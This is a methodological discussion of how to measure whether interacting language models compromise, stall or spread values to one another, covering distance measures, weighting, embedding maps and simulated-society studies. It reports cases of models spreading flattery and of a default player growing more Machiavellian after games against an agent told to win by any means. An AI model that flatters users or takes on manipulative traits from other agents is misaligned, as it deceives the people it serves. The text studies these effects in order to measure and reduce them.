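| Correlation between honesty and deference | Each model's movement | Direct distance | Detour ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 6.67 | 12.65 | 1.05 | Compromise |
| 0 | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41 | Novel norm |
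| 0.8 | 6.67 | 4.22 | 3.16 | Novel norm |

If the correlation is negative, the less honest models in the reference set tend to be more deferential. The end point, (−2, 2), fits this pattern, so it counts as lying roughly between two unusual starting profiles. If the correlation is positive, the end point is the unusual combination. But if most existing models flatter users, flattery counts as normal under Mahalanobis distance, which is a poor reason to call the outcome a compromise.

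The label changes at a correlation of about −0.28, but an estimate from a small reference set is too imprecise to show which side of that value the true correlation is on. With twelve models, an estimate of −0.28 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 0.35, which includes correlations that would produce either label.

For the full battery of 28 propensities, $\Sigma$ has 406 distinct entries. The formula requires its inverse, which exists only if the reference set has at least 29 models. Reliable estimates require many more. The OECD handbook recommends four or five times as many cases as variables for discriminant analysis, a related method that uses Mahalanobis distance to compare groups. As a rough guide, that would mean 112 to 140 models. Models from the same developer may also be too similar to count as independent cases.

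Near-duplicate scales create a further problem. If two scales have a correlation of 0.95, profiles that differ by one point in opposite directions on them are about six times as far apart as profiles that differ by one point in the same direction on both. If the opposite differences are only measurement error, this error can dominate the distance.

### Ways to justify weights

The OECD handbook describes weights as essentially value judgments, whichever method produces them, and warns that a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange. Weighting honesty 4 to 1 against deference means treating one point of honesty as worth four points of deference, which is a stronger commitment than saying that honesty matters more.

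The most direct way to justify weights is to ask experts how important each dimension is. In the budget method, experts divide 100 points among the dimensions, and the average allocations become the weights. Experts may give more points to the problem they consider most urgent, even if it is not the most important. According to the handbook, the method is suitable for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so it would work better for the battery's five clusters than for its 28 propensities. Comparing every pair of propensities instead would take 378 judgments per expert.

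People may also disagree about which dimensions matter most. Suppose A's developer gives honesty four times the weight of deference, and B's developer does the reverse. Each developer will find that the other's model did 80% of the moving, so each can conclude that it gave way.

Even agreed weights may not have the intended effect. In the 2009 Human Development Index, GDP per capita had a weight of 33% and school enrollment had 11%. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding one indicator fixed would reduce the variance of the countries' scores by an average of 84% for GDP and 81% for enrollment, because the indicators were strongly correlated. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each indicator's contribution to the variance match its stated weight. However, the method applies to composite scores, and using it for distances between profiles would need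 separate justification.

Weights could instead reflect expected harm, so that a shift counts for more if it would do more damage in deployment. But harm may not grow evenly along a scale, and giving every point the same weight cannot reflect this. On the cooperativeness scale, for example, going from a bias that yields when stakes are high to one that never yields could matter far more than a change of the same size near zero.

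Harms can also interact. The OECD handbook cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together damaged plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Low honesty and high deference might interact in the same way, since a dishonest model may be more persuasive when it also agrees with the user. A weighted sum of the two shifts would miss this interaction, whatever the weights.

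Predictive value is easier to test, because a researcher can check which propensities improve predictions of a model's behavior. Romero and colleagues describe earlier work that compared a classifier trained on the capabilities each task demands with one trained on those demands plus the models' estimated propensities. Adding propensities made a difference for ultracrepidarianism on benchmarks where half the questions could not be answered from the accompanying text. However, weights based on predictive value depend on the task. A propensity that is irrelevant to answering questions may be decisive in a negotiation, and rare but serious behavior may contribute little to average accuracy.

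Weighting the clusters equally prevents the ten value scales from dominating the two survival scales. But it gives each survival propensity 10% of the total weight and each value 2%, so risk aversion counts five times as much as tradition. Moving a propensity to another cluster would also change the weights. Romero and colleagues say their clustering does not show how propensities interact or form a hierarchy, so it gives little reason to treat the clusters as equally important.

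### Sensitivity analysis

None of these justifications is decisive, so a researcher can test how much the result depends on the weights. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) notes that an index also depends on how its indicators are selected, measured, normalized and combined, so a test that changes only the weights may miss other sources of disagreement.

The OECD handbook demonstrates a broader test on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. Changing only the weighting method placed Norway anywhere from 5th to 16th among 23 countries. In the full test, each run randomly selected a normalization method, an indicator to leave out (if any), a way of combining the indicators, a weighting method and one of 20 experts. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original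 rank.

The handbook then uses Sobol' indices to estimate how much each choice contributed to the variation. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ is one of the choices, the first-order index is

$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E(Y\mid X_i)\big)}{V(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average result across the options for $X_i$, and the denominator is the total variance. A second index, the total effect, also includes the choice's interactions with the other choices. The table gives both indices for the average shift in rank.

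| Choice | First-order index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Way of combining indicators | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Choice of expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so about half of the variation came from interactions between choices, which changing one choice at a time would not have revealed.

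Normalization had little effect in this test, but it could still matter for model profiles. One method of combining indicators used only the countries' rank order, which the normalization methods don't change. The test also used the same 23 countries throughout, so it didn't measure the effect of changing the reference set.

The same method applies to the constructed trade. Suppose each run draws a weight for each dimension uniformly between 0 and 1, multiplies the scores by these weights, and then calculates either city-block or Euclidean distance, chosen with equal probability. Over many runs, 33% of the labels are "compromise", 35% are "novel norm", and 16% are contagion in each direction.

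For whether the outcome is a compromise, the first-order index is 0.50 for the distance measure and 0.25 for the weights. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.25. Settling the measure would therefore remove more uncertainty about this label than settling the weights.

These percentages depend on which options are included and how often each is drawn, so they are not probabilities that a label is correct. If there are good reasons to keep the ratio of the weights below 3 to 1, city-block distance always gives a compromise and Euclidean distance always gives a novel norm. More random draws cannot resolve that disagreement, so the researcher has to decide whether low honesty combined with high deference is a new kind of behavior or two separate concessions.

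## Networks of interacting models: distances between free-text responses

When models talk freely, researchers may not know in advance which propensities will matter, so they can embed the models' answers and compare the embeddings instead of named propensities. The coordinates of an embedding don't have names, so researchers can't argue about how to weight them. How much tone counts relative to content depends on the embedding model, so the choice of embedding model can change the outcome label.

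### From answers to a map

Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models*, introduced a method for comparing models in this way, which they call the perspective space. It has four steps:

1. Ask every model the same $m$ questions.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with one embedding model, and stack the vectors into a table with one row per question. This table is the model's profile.
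3. Compute the distance between every pair of tables.
4. Apply multidimensional scaling, which places the models on a map of a few dimensions so that distances on the map match the computed ones as closely as possible.

The distance in step 3 is the Frobenius norm of the difference between two tables. It is the ordinary straight-line distance, summed over all the questions:

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert x_j-y_j\rVert^2}$$

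Here $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the two models' embedded answers to question $j$. The embedding model is separate from the models under study, so the method also works for systems such as GPT and Claude, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. To follow models over time, researchers repeat the questions after every round and place each model at each round on one map.

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to machine translations from English into Zulu.

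### One outlier among six models

Helm and colleagues tested the method on networks of small models, each with 410 million parameters. In one experiment, they trained five models on questions and answers about society and culture, and a sixth on science and mathematics. They call this outlier the adversarial model.

In each round, a model sent 100 questions to another model and then trained on the replies. In ordinary rounds, the five similar models learned only from each other. Every second, fifth or tenth round, a chosen set of targets learned from the outlier, while the other models could learn from the targets. The outlier never learned from another model.

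The results below are for contact every second round. Helm and colleagues tracked only the first dimension of the map.

| Targeted models | What happened to the gap between the five models and the outlier |
|---|---|
| None | It grew |
| One | It stayed about the same, while the target swung back and forth |
| Two | It slowly shrank |
| Five | It quickly closed |

When the outlier targeted two models, the average non-targeted model was closer to the outlier by round 20 than to its own starting position. Helm and colleagues concluded that the outlier had compromised the entire system by targeting a minority of its models.

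The working rule gives the same label, at least on the first dimension. Suppose the non-targeted models' average starts at 0 and the outlier starts at 1. If the average ends nearer to 1 than to 0 without passing 1, less than half the gap remains. The end point lies between the two starting points, so the detour ratio is 1. The outlier has not moved, so all the movement is in the average, and the label is contagion. The rule would have given that label as soon as the average passed 0.2.

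But the outlier could not learn, so compromise was impossible and any narrowing of the gap along this line had to count as contagion. The experiment shows that a fixed model can move a network towards it through two members, but not which side would have moved if both could learn.

Using a single dimension could also hide a different outcome. Suppose the average ends at 0.6 on the first dimension but has also drifted 0.7 on a second, where the outlier is still at 0. The full distance to the outlier is then $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.7^2}\approx 0.81$, and the label becomes stalemate. Helm and colleagues found that the first dimension followed the changes in their networks well, though they say more complicated cases may need more dimensions.

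The outcome label also depends on when the target is measured. A lone target swung between the outlier's position and that of its peers, so it could count as contagion if measured just after contact with the outlier, and as a stalemate if measured a round later.

"Compromised" is also a strong word for what the distances measured. All 200 test questions came from science and mathematics, the outlier's own subject, so a model that moved towards the outlier may simply have learned some science. Helm and colleagues report in the preprint's appendix that they used the same outlier in every run and changed the other five models, so the finding rests on one outlier.

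### Relevant and irrelevant questions

The choice of questions determines which differences the map can show. Helm and colleagues showed this with fifteen models, five trained on each of three topics. Questions relevant to those topics separated the three groups more clearly than questions on other subjects.

A follow-up paper, *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect. The researchers fine-tuned 50 versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, half of them on data that included questions about politics and government. They then used the models' positions on the map to try to tell the two halves apart. Ten questions about politics worked about as well as 50 questions on unrelated topics.

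The unrelated questions did better than chance when there were enough of them. Helm and colleagues explain that the two kinds of training data differ in general word use, which affects a model's answers on any topic. An embedding distance can therefore pick up differences in wording even when the questions don't concern the topic on which the training data differ.

This can change the outcome label from compromise to stalemate. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks two models ten relevant questions. On each one, their answers start 1 apart and both end at the midpoint. The researcher also asks some irrelevant questions, on which the answers stay 1 apart because the models phrase things differently.

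| Relevant questions | Irrelevant questions | Remaining gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Compromise |
| 10 | 10 | $\sqrt{10/20}\approx 0.71$ | Compromise |
| 10 | 20 | $\sqrt{20/30}\approx 0.82$ | Stalemate |

A broad set of questions dilutes a change confined to a few topics, while a narrow set can make a local change look general. The label should therefore name the topics it covers.

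### One answer or an average of several

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the follow-up asks each question $r$ times and averages the embedded answers before computing distances. The label can depend on the number of repeats, though the experiments use only $r=1$.

Consider two made-up models whose average answers to each question start 1 apart and end at the same midpoint. Each single answer also differs from its model's average by a random amount, with a mean squared length of 1. Averaging $r$ answers reduces that mean square to $1/r$. For two profiles whose averages are $D$ apart, the typical measured distance is then

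$$\sqrt{D^2+\frac{2}{r}}$$

The random part never averages out to zero, because a distance cannot be negative. The table applies the working rule to the typical distances.

| Answers per question | Remaining gap | Detour ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | not needed | Stalemate |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.34 | Novel norm |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.15 | Compromise |

The models behave the same way in all three rows and agree completely on average at the end. With one answer per question, random variation keeps their profiles apart, and the outcome looks like a stalemate. With three, the gap has visibly closed, but random variation makes the end point appear to lie off the line between the starts. Asking more questions does not help, because each new question adds its own random variation. Collecting more answers per question, or correcting for the variation between repeats, solves the problem.

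The number of answers needed probably depends on their length. Browder and colleagues generated ten translations of each sentence and found that the embeddings varied more for shorter sentences. Their data are translations rather than opinions, but a test that asks for one-sentence answers could have the same problem.

Averaging also hides whether answers are split between extremes or clustered in the middle, as it can in surveys. The follow-up suggests replacing the distance between averages with one defined on the whole distribution of responses. Helm and colleagues don't expect this to be better in every case, because it may require more computation and depend differently on the choice of questions. It would also need many answers per question, since a single answer doesn't show how answers are distributed.

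### Straight-line or cosine distance

In *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain why they chose straight-line distance. Their agents were copies of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, each with its own small database of sentences about flowers. In every round, each agent described the prettiest flower in one sentence, then interacted with one of the $k$ agents whose embedded sentences were nearest to its own. With a set probability, that neighbor mirrored the agent by repeating the agent's answer back to it. Otherwise, the neighbor gave its own answer, which the agent added to its database.

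McGuinness and colleagues preferred straight-line to cosine distance because they expected to extend the work to several questions. Each agent's answers would then form a table, for which the Frobenius norm is a common choice. This makes straight-line distance convenient but doesn't show which measure better reflects how similar two sentences are.

If every embedding has length 1, straight-line distance and cosine distance rank pairs of single answers identically, because the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance. They can still give different labels, because squaring makes the remaining fraction of a partly closed gap smaller. The same is true of Jensen-Shannon distance and divergence.

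When answers are averaged, even the ranking can change. The average of several vectors of length 1 gets shorter as the answers vary more. Cosine distance ignores that length, so it can be zero between a consistent model and an erratic one.

In this experiment, the distance measure also affected who interacted with whom. The 30 agents typically settled into several stable groups when $k$ was small, and into one group when $k$ was about half the number of agents. Helm and colleagues used distance in a similar way in a network of 25 models, where from round 21 each model could learn only from its nearest neighbor. A different measure might have picked different neighbors, which would have changed the models' behavior as well as the label.

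### Log-likelihood vectors

Researchers can do without an embedding model if they can read the probabilities that each model gives to a fixed set of texts. Takase, Oyama and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, start from $N$ prompts $x_s$, each paired with a response $y_s$. For model $i$, they record the logarithm of the probability that it would give that response:

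$$\ell_{is}=\log p_i(y_s\mid x_s)$$

Subtracting the model's average from each entry gives a centered vector $\xi_i$. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors approximates the KL divergence between the models, averaged over the prompts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\lVert\xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose one model gives four texts the log-likelihoods −2, −4, −3 and −3, and another gives each −3. Both average −3, so the centered vectors differ by 1, −1, 0 and 0. The squared distance is 2, and the estimated divergence is 2/8, or 0.25.

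This procedure avoids random variation between answers because the models write nothing new. When Takase and colleagues tested it on eight models, its distances had a rank correlation of 0.94 with direct estimates of KL divergence averaged over both directions, and tended to rise with distances between embedded responses. The correlation means that the two methods rank pairs of models in nearly the same order, but they could still produce different labels.

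The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts, and it can fail badly when they are far apart. In one constructed example on moral verdicts, model A starts at (0.99, 0.01), model B starts at (0.5, 0.5), and both end at (0.75, 0.25). With each verdict used once as a fixed text, the formula gives a starting divergence of 2.64, but the true value is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other.

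The label also changes. With the square root of the formula, which satisfies the triangle inequality, A makes 76% of the movement, and the outcome is contagion from B to A rather than the compromise found with Jensen-Shannon distance. This happens because log-likelihoods turn probabilities into odds on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1% to 25% is very large. On that scale, the point halfway between A and B is about (0.91, 0.09), compared with about (0.75, 0.25) for an equal mixture of the two.

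Very unlikely texts can dominate such a distance, so Takase and colleagues raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a common floor. This floor works much like a smoothing constant.

They compared the same model under different prompts, for instance with "Let's think step by step" added, but did not study models in conversation. A researcher could compare a model before and after a debate in the same way, by adding the transcript to the prompt. So far, this works only for models with public weights, which rules out most of the commercial systems in the debates described here.

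### Shared wording and shared values

Two models can come to sound alike without agreeing, and two studies cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) make this a practical concern. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) found that interacting GPT-3.5 agents aligned their language with a partner's to different degrees depending on their personality profiles. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that models can infer a partner's characteristics from cues such as linguistic style and adapt to them.

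An embedding distance may count such accommodation as movement, and so affect the outcome label. For example, an embedding could have one coordinate for stance and one for tone. Model A starts at (−1, −1), opposed and formal, and model B starts at (1, 1), in favor and chatty. After the interaction, A has adopted B's tone but kept its stance, so it is at (−1, 1), and B has not moved.

| Embedding | Remaining gap | Detour ratio | Label |
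|---|---|---|---|
| Stance and tone spread equally | 0.71 | 1.14 | Contagion from B to A |
| Stance spread twice as far | 0.89 | not needed | Stalemate |

The first label is correct for tone but wrong for stance. If the researcher reports it as the spread of B's values, readers will assume that A's stance changed.

Helm and colleagues advise that a general-purpose embedding model should capture most of the differences between models, and that a specialized one suits subtle differences. This advice may not settle the choice between the two embeddings in the table, since both could be general-purpose models. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model would at least reveal a label that depends on the first. Ko and Geiping did this for one of their results and found a similar pattern.

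Recording the content of responses separately from their embeddings also helps. McGuinness and colleagues used embeddings to choose each agent's neighbors but grouped the agents by the flower each one named. Two agents that praised roses belonged to the same group however differently they put it. An agent that praised roses might have been closer in embedding distance to one that praised tulips in nearly the same words than to another that praised roses in different words.

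Takase and colleagues offer a partial correction for log-likelihoods. They subtract the response's log-likelihood without a prompt from its log-likelihood with the prompt. The difference reflects how strongly the model connects the response to the question, so a general preference for certain wording should count for less. They tested this on training data, where it sometimes helped, but did not test it on values.

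### Embeddings, traits and stances in the same debates

Ko and Geiping recorded the same debates in three ways, so we can check whether the records agree. They paired seven models, most of them small or inexpensive, for 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In each debate, one model was assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each model also debated a copy of itself, and they used the end point of this self-play debate as the model's starting profile for comparison.

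For a model A that debates B, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the embedded final replies in self-play, and $m_A$ A's embedded final reply to B. Ko and Geiping measure how far A moved along the line towards B:

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

The partnerward pull is 0 when there is no movement towards the partner and 1 when the movement goes all the way. Movement away from the line is measured separately, as a fraction of the line's length.

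The table shows five of the pairs. The remaining gap comes from the published figures, and the last column shows the working rule applied to the full embedding distance.

| Pair | Remaining gap | Model that moved more along the line | Difference in pull | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 0.32 | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.36 | Probably novel norm |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 0.47 | Gemini Flash | 0.25 | Probably novel norm |
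| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 0.63 | Gemini Flash | 0.48 | Probably novel norm |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 0.96 | Nemotron | 0.54 | Stalemate |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | 1.01 | Grok 4.1 | 0.33 | Stalemate |

Nine of the 17 published comparisons, including every one that involves Grok, leave more than 80% of the gap and count as stalemates. The other eight would probably be novel norms because the models drifted so far off the line. Every model's average drift was between 0.73 and 0.89 of the line's length. The detour ratio is about 1.73 if two models each move halfway along the line, drift by 0.8 of its length and finish 0.76 of its length apart, which are values close to the study's averages.

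Ko and Geiping interpret the same data differently. They write in the conference abstract of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that the end points usually fall between the two self-play regions. This is true of positions along the line but leaves out the drift. Their main conclusion is that influence is unequal, with Claude Haiku drawing other models towards it and moving little itself, which resembles contagion.

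The two measures give very different results for Claude's debates with Nemotron. If Claude's pull in that pair was near its average of 0.27, Nemotron's was about 0.80. On that assumption, Nemotron accounted for about 75% of the movement along the line, which is right at the cut-off for contagion. Measured by full distance, almost none of the gap closed.

Some of the drift may be a new way of talking that neither model shows with its own copy, and some may be the same kind of random variation that pushed the constructed example towards "novel norm", so neither reading is clearly right. Ko and Geiping also computed a version of the drift corrected for chance, and a label should be based on that version.

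For the second record, another model scored every turn on eight conversational traits, such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for meta-commentary in self-play, and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Claude's partners made more such remarks with Claude than with copies of themselves. This supports the idea of contagion, although it was a conversational habit that spread. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, so which model counts as the source depends on the trait.

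For the third record, each model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic after every turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had been assigned, which looks like compromise. In some debates, GPT became more supportive of the statement it had been assigned to oppose. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

The embeddings and stances are consistent for Gemini and GPT, whose replies became more alike as their positions softened, but not for Grok. Ko and Geiping report that Grok's debates grew similar in embedding space while the stances stayed apart. They were comparing how close supporters and opposers ended up on the map. The table measures the remaining gap, which is a different comparison, and there Grok hardly approached any partner.

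If the label is meant to describe values, the stance ratings are the most direct of the three records. But they are self-reports, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that what models say about themselves can differ from how they act. A stronger test would compare the decisions the models make before and after the debate.

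## Simulated societies: starting profiles, control runs and measurement noise

An outcome label depends on the starting profiles as well as the distance measure. In a simulated society, researchers assign each agent values to act out, so an agent's starting profile could be either the assigned values or the values it first expressed. These can be far apart, and choosing the wrong one can make agents appear to have influenced each other when they did not.

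### Personas that did not express their assigned values

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey respondents. Each persona combined a respondent's age, country, religion, job and other details with one of three levels on each of two value dimensions. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular-rational values, such as science and autonomy. The other runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and creativity.

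Each persona had about six conversations with partners from other cultural backgrounds, on topics such as water limits for farmers. A summary of each conversation went into the persona's memory for the next. The dataset contains 3,895 conversations. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each persona's values on a five-level scale: strongly on one side, leaning to that side, balanced, leaning to the other side, and strongly on the other side. It gave one rating for the first two conversations and one for the whole history. Under the strict scheme, a persona counts as faithful if its first rating is on the assigned side. The lenient scheme also accepts "balanced". Drift is a change between the two ratings.

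| Model | Faithful at first, strict | Faithful at first, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Under the strict scheme, more than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values at the start, whichever model played them. A persuasive communication style, which the researchers assigned at random, was the strongest predictor of failure. Removing the demographic details raised strict faithfulness to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. But that test used only 82 personas, chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly, so part of the improvement may come from the different mix of values.

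The low drift rates are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because three features of the setup could make the drift look smaller. The prompt told the agents that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change. The judge's rating of the whole history also included the first two conversations, about a third of the total. The judge also gave both ratings in the same reply.

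### Three labels from two starting profiles

Suppose the scale runs from 1 (strong survival values) to 5 (strong self-expression values). A researcher assigns survival values to persona A and self-expression values to persona B. In their first conversations, A scores 1 as intended, but B scores only 2. Neither score changes after that. The table applies the working rule to this example.

| Starting profiles | A's score | B's score | Remaining gap | Detour ratio | Label |
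|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, placed at 1 and 5 | 1 to 1 | 5 to 2 | 0.25 | 1 | Contagion from A to B |
| Assigned, placed at 2 and 4 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Novel norm |
| First observed | 1 to 1 | 2 to 2 | 1 | not needed | Stalemate |

Only the last row describes what happened during the conversations. In the first row, B's failure to play its role looks like movement towards A. The second row differs from the first only in where the researcher places the assigned values on the judge's scale. The assignment has three levels and the scale has five, so "survival" could be either 1 or 2.

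The same problem can affect a whole population. Atif and colleagues compared the personas' assigned values with their final ones and found that the share with both traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. So few personas drifted that most of this shift was probably already present in the first two conversations, rather than caused by the agents persuading each other to adopt survival values.

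The first observed profile may already reflect a partner's influence, because each persona had a partner in those conversations. B might have scored 5 on its own and moved to 2 within minutes of meeting A. Having B discuss the same topics alone beforehand would show whether A quickly influenced B or B never adopted its assigned persona. The assigned profile is still the right reference for judging whether the simulation represents the people it is based on.

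### Moves that a coarse scale hides

A three-level scale can hide real movement. Suppose persona A moves from 1 to 2 on the five-level scale and persona B moves from 5 to 4, which is a compromise by Wasserstein distance. If the researcher merges "strongly" with "leaning", neither persona changes category, so the outcome is a stalemate. But a persona close to a boundary can change category after a very small move.

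Switching from the study's strict scheme to its lenient one cuts Gemini's drift rate from 3.9% to 1.0%, even though the conversations and the judge's ratings stay the same. Many small shifts can therefore occur even when the drift rate on a coarse scale is low, so a label should come from the finest scale on which the ratings are reliable.

### ValueFlow: changing one value at a time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the disagreement themselves. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) push some agents towards or away from a single value and measure how far another agent follows. They study 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychology questionnaire, and ask ten yes-or-no questions about each. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10, reversing the score where "yes" would mean rejecting the value. The agent's score for a value is the average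 of these scores.

In the basic experiment, the target agent reads the answers of five other agents before giving its own. Some of the five have instructions to strongly endorse or reject the value. The researchers vary the strength of this push and fit a straight line:

$$y_i=\beta\,\bar{x}_i+c+\epsilon_i$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average score of the five agents in setting $i$, $y_i$ is the target's score, $c$ is a constant and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. The slope $\beta$ is the target's susceptibility. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a two-point rise in the five agents' average goes with a one-point rise in the target's score.

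Averaged over all 56 values, susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. These models are no longer the strongest available. Susceptibility varied more between values than between models. For Qwen3-8B, the slope for preserving one's public image was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.44), while values concerned with the welfare of others averaged 0.45. When the researchers repeated the test with new questions, the ranking of values was only moderately stable, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

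If we assume that the target would agree with the other agents when nobody pushes them, susceptibility $\beta$ is the fraction of the gap that the target closes after a push moves their average. A fraction $1-\beta$ of the gap remains, so the working rule gives a stalemate when $\beta$ is below 0.2 and contagion from 0.2 up to full agreement. All five model averages would count as contagion.

For networks of agents, ValueFlow uses a second measure, system susceptibility. The researchers push one agent and compare the final agents' scores with those from a run without the push:

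$$\text{system susceptibility}=\frac{1}{nD}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|s'_k-s_k|$$

Here $n$ is the number of final agents, $s_k$ and $s'_k$ are the scores of final agent $k$ without and with the push, and $D$ is the size of the intended change in the pushed agent. In one set of 60 tests, system susceptibility averaged 0.10, but the most affected final agent shifted by an average of 0.20. An average over the network can therefore look like a stalemate even though one agent has clearly changed.

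One agent's influence can also persist through a chain of agents. Liu and colleagues had three agents plan, draft and revise an opinion piece, and told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns. Another judge scored the final text 6.89 for detachment on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.00 when the planner had no such instruction.

Measuring one value at a time removes the need to weight honesty against deference or to choose between Euclidean and cosine distance. The researchers also know the direction of influence because they decide which agent to push. But the pushed agents follow fixed instructions, so the basic experiment cannot produce a compromise in which both sides give way. It also cannot detect a trade across two values or a side effect on one of the other 55. Detecting that a model had become more ambitious and less honest would require two separate tests,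 and even those would not show whether both changes happened in the same conversation.

### Control runs

The run without a push in ValueFlow is a control, meaning a run that leaves out the suspected cause. A control should leave out as little else as possible. To check whether the target was responding to values or merely to confident language, Liu and colleagues also tried an assertive push that expressed no particular value. For ten values, the target's score varied by 1.94 points under this push and by 6.12 under the usual one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference, about 68% of the variation under the usual push, to the values.

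This estimate is rough because both figures are ranges (the highest score minus the lowest). A range is positive unless every score is identical, so part of the 1.94 could be ordinary variation rather than a response to confident language.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which players can cooperate or betray each other. Before and after the game, one of the agents answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Each trait score is the share of answers that express the trait. The study covers more than 3,500 games.

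In the uniform games, all three players had the default instructions to be competitive. In the mixed games, the default player faced one player told to be benevolent and another told to win by any means. The table shows the average change in the default player's Machiavellianism score.

| Model | Uniform games | Mixed games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
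| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.01 |

The Llama result is good evidence that the other players' instructions mattered. For DeepSeek, more than half of the increase also appeared in the uniform games, so attributing the whole 0.25 increase to contagion would overstate the malicious player's effect. The Qwen player became less Machiavellian in both settings.

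The uniform games do not show what caused the changes they share with the mixed games. A default player may have become more ruthless because its equally competitive partners betrayed it. It may also have changed because of the rules and payoffs, the length of the conversation or answering the questionnaire a second time. Chang and colleagues suggest that models attend less to their original instructions as a conversation gets longer.

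A run without partners would help to distinguish these explanations. The agent could read the same rules and play the same number of rounds against random moves, with neutral text of similar length replacing the other players' messages. If its Machiavellianism still rose by 0.14, the partners would not be needed to explain DeepSeek's change in the uniform games. If it did not rise, the partners would be the likely cause. A simpler control would give the questionnaire twice with nothing in between.

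Another result from the study makes such a control more important. DeepSeek's increase in Machiavellianism grew from 0.25 to 0.38 when the default instructions were repeated before every reply in the mixed games. The other players had the same kinds of instructions as before, so a change in one agent's prompt can look like stronger influence from its partners.

The published tables also give movement only for the default player, not for its partners, so they are not enough to calculate the working rule's share of movement.

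### The noise floor

Giving the questionnaire twice with nothing in between also shows how much a profile varies when the model has not changed. The noise floor is the typical distance between such repeats, though it can be set more cautiously at the distance that only 5% of repeats exceed. The repeats need the same questions, number of answers, judge and distance measure as the real comparison.

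The floor is above zero because, as with the embedded answers, random errors do not cancel out in a distance. Suppose a model chooses among five answers with equal probability, and a researcher collects 100 answers before an interaction and 100 after it. Even if nothing has changed, the expected total variation between the two samples is about 0.11. The expected Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, is about 0.05, so a floor calculated with one measure cannot be used for the other.

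Adding dimensions makes the problem worse. If each of 28 propensity scores has a standard error of 0.1, the typical Euclidean distance between two measurements of an unchanged model is

$$\sqrt{28\times 2\times 0.1^2}\approx 0.75$$

A real change of half a point on one propensity would raise this only to about 0.90. A researcher looking at the total distance could easily miss the change, although it would stand out on that propensity alone.

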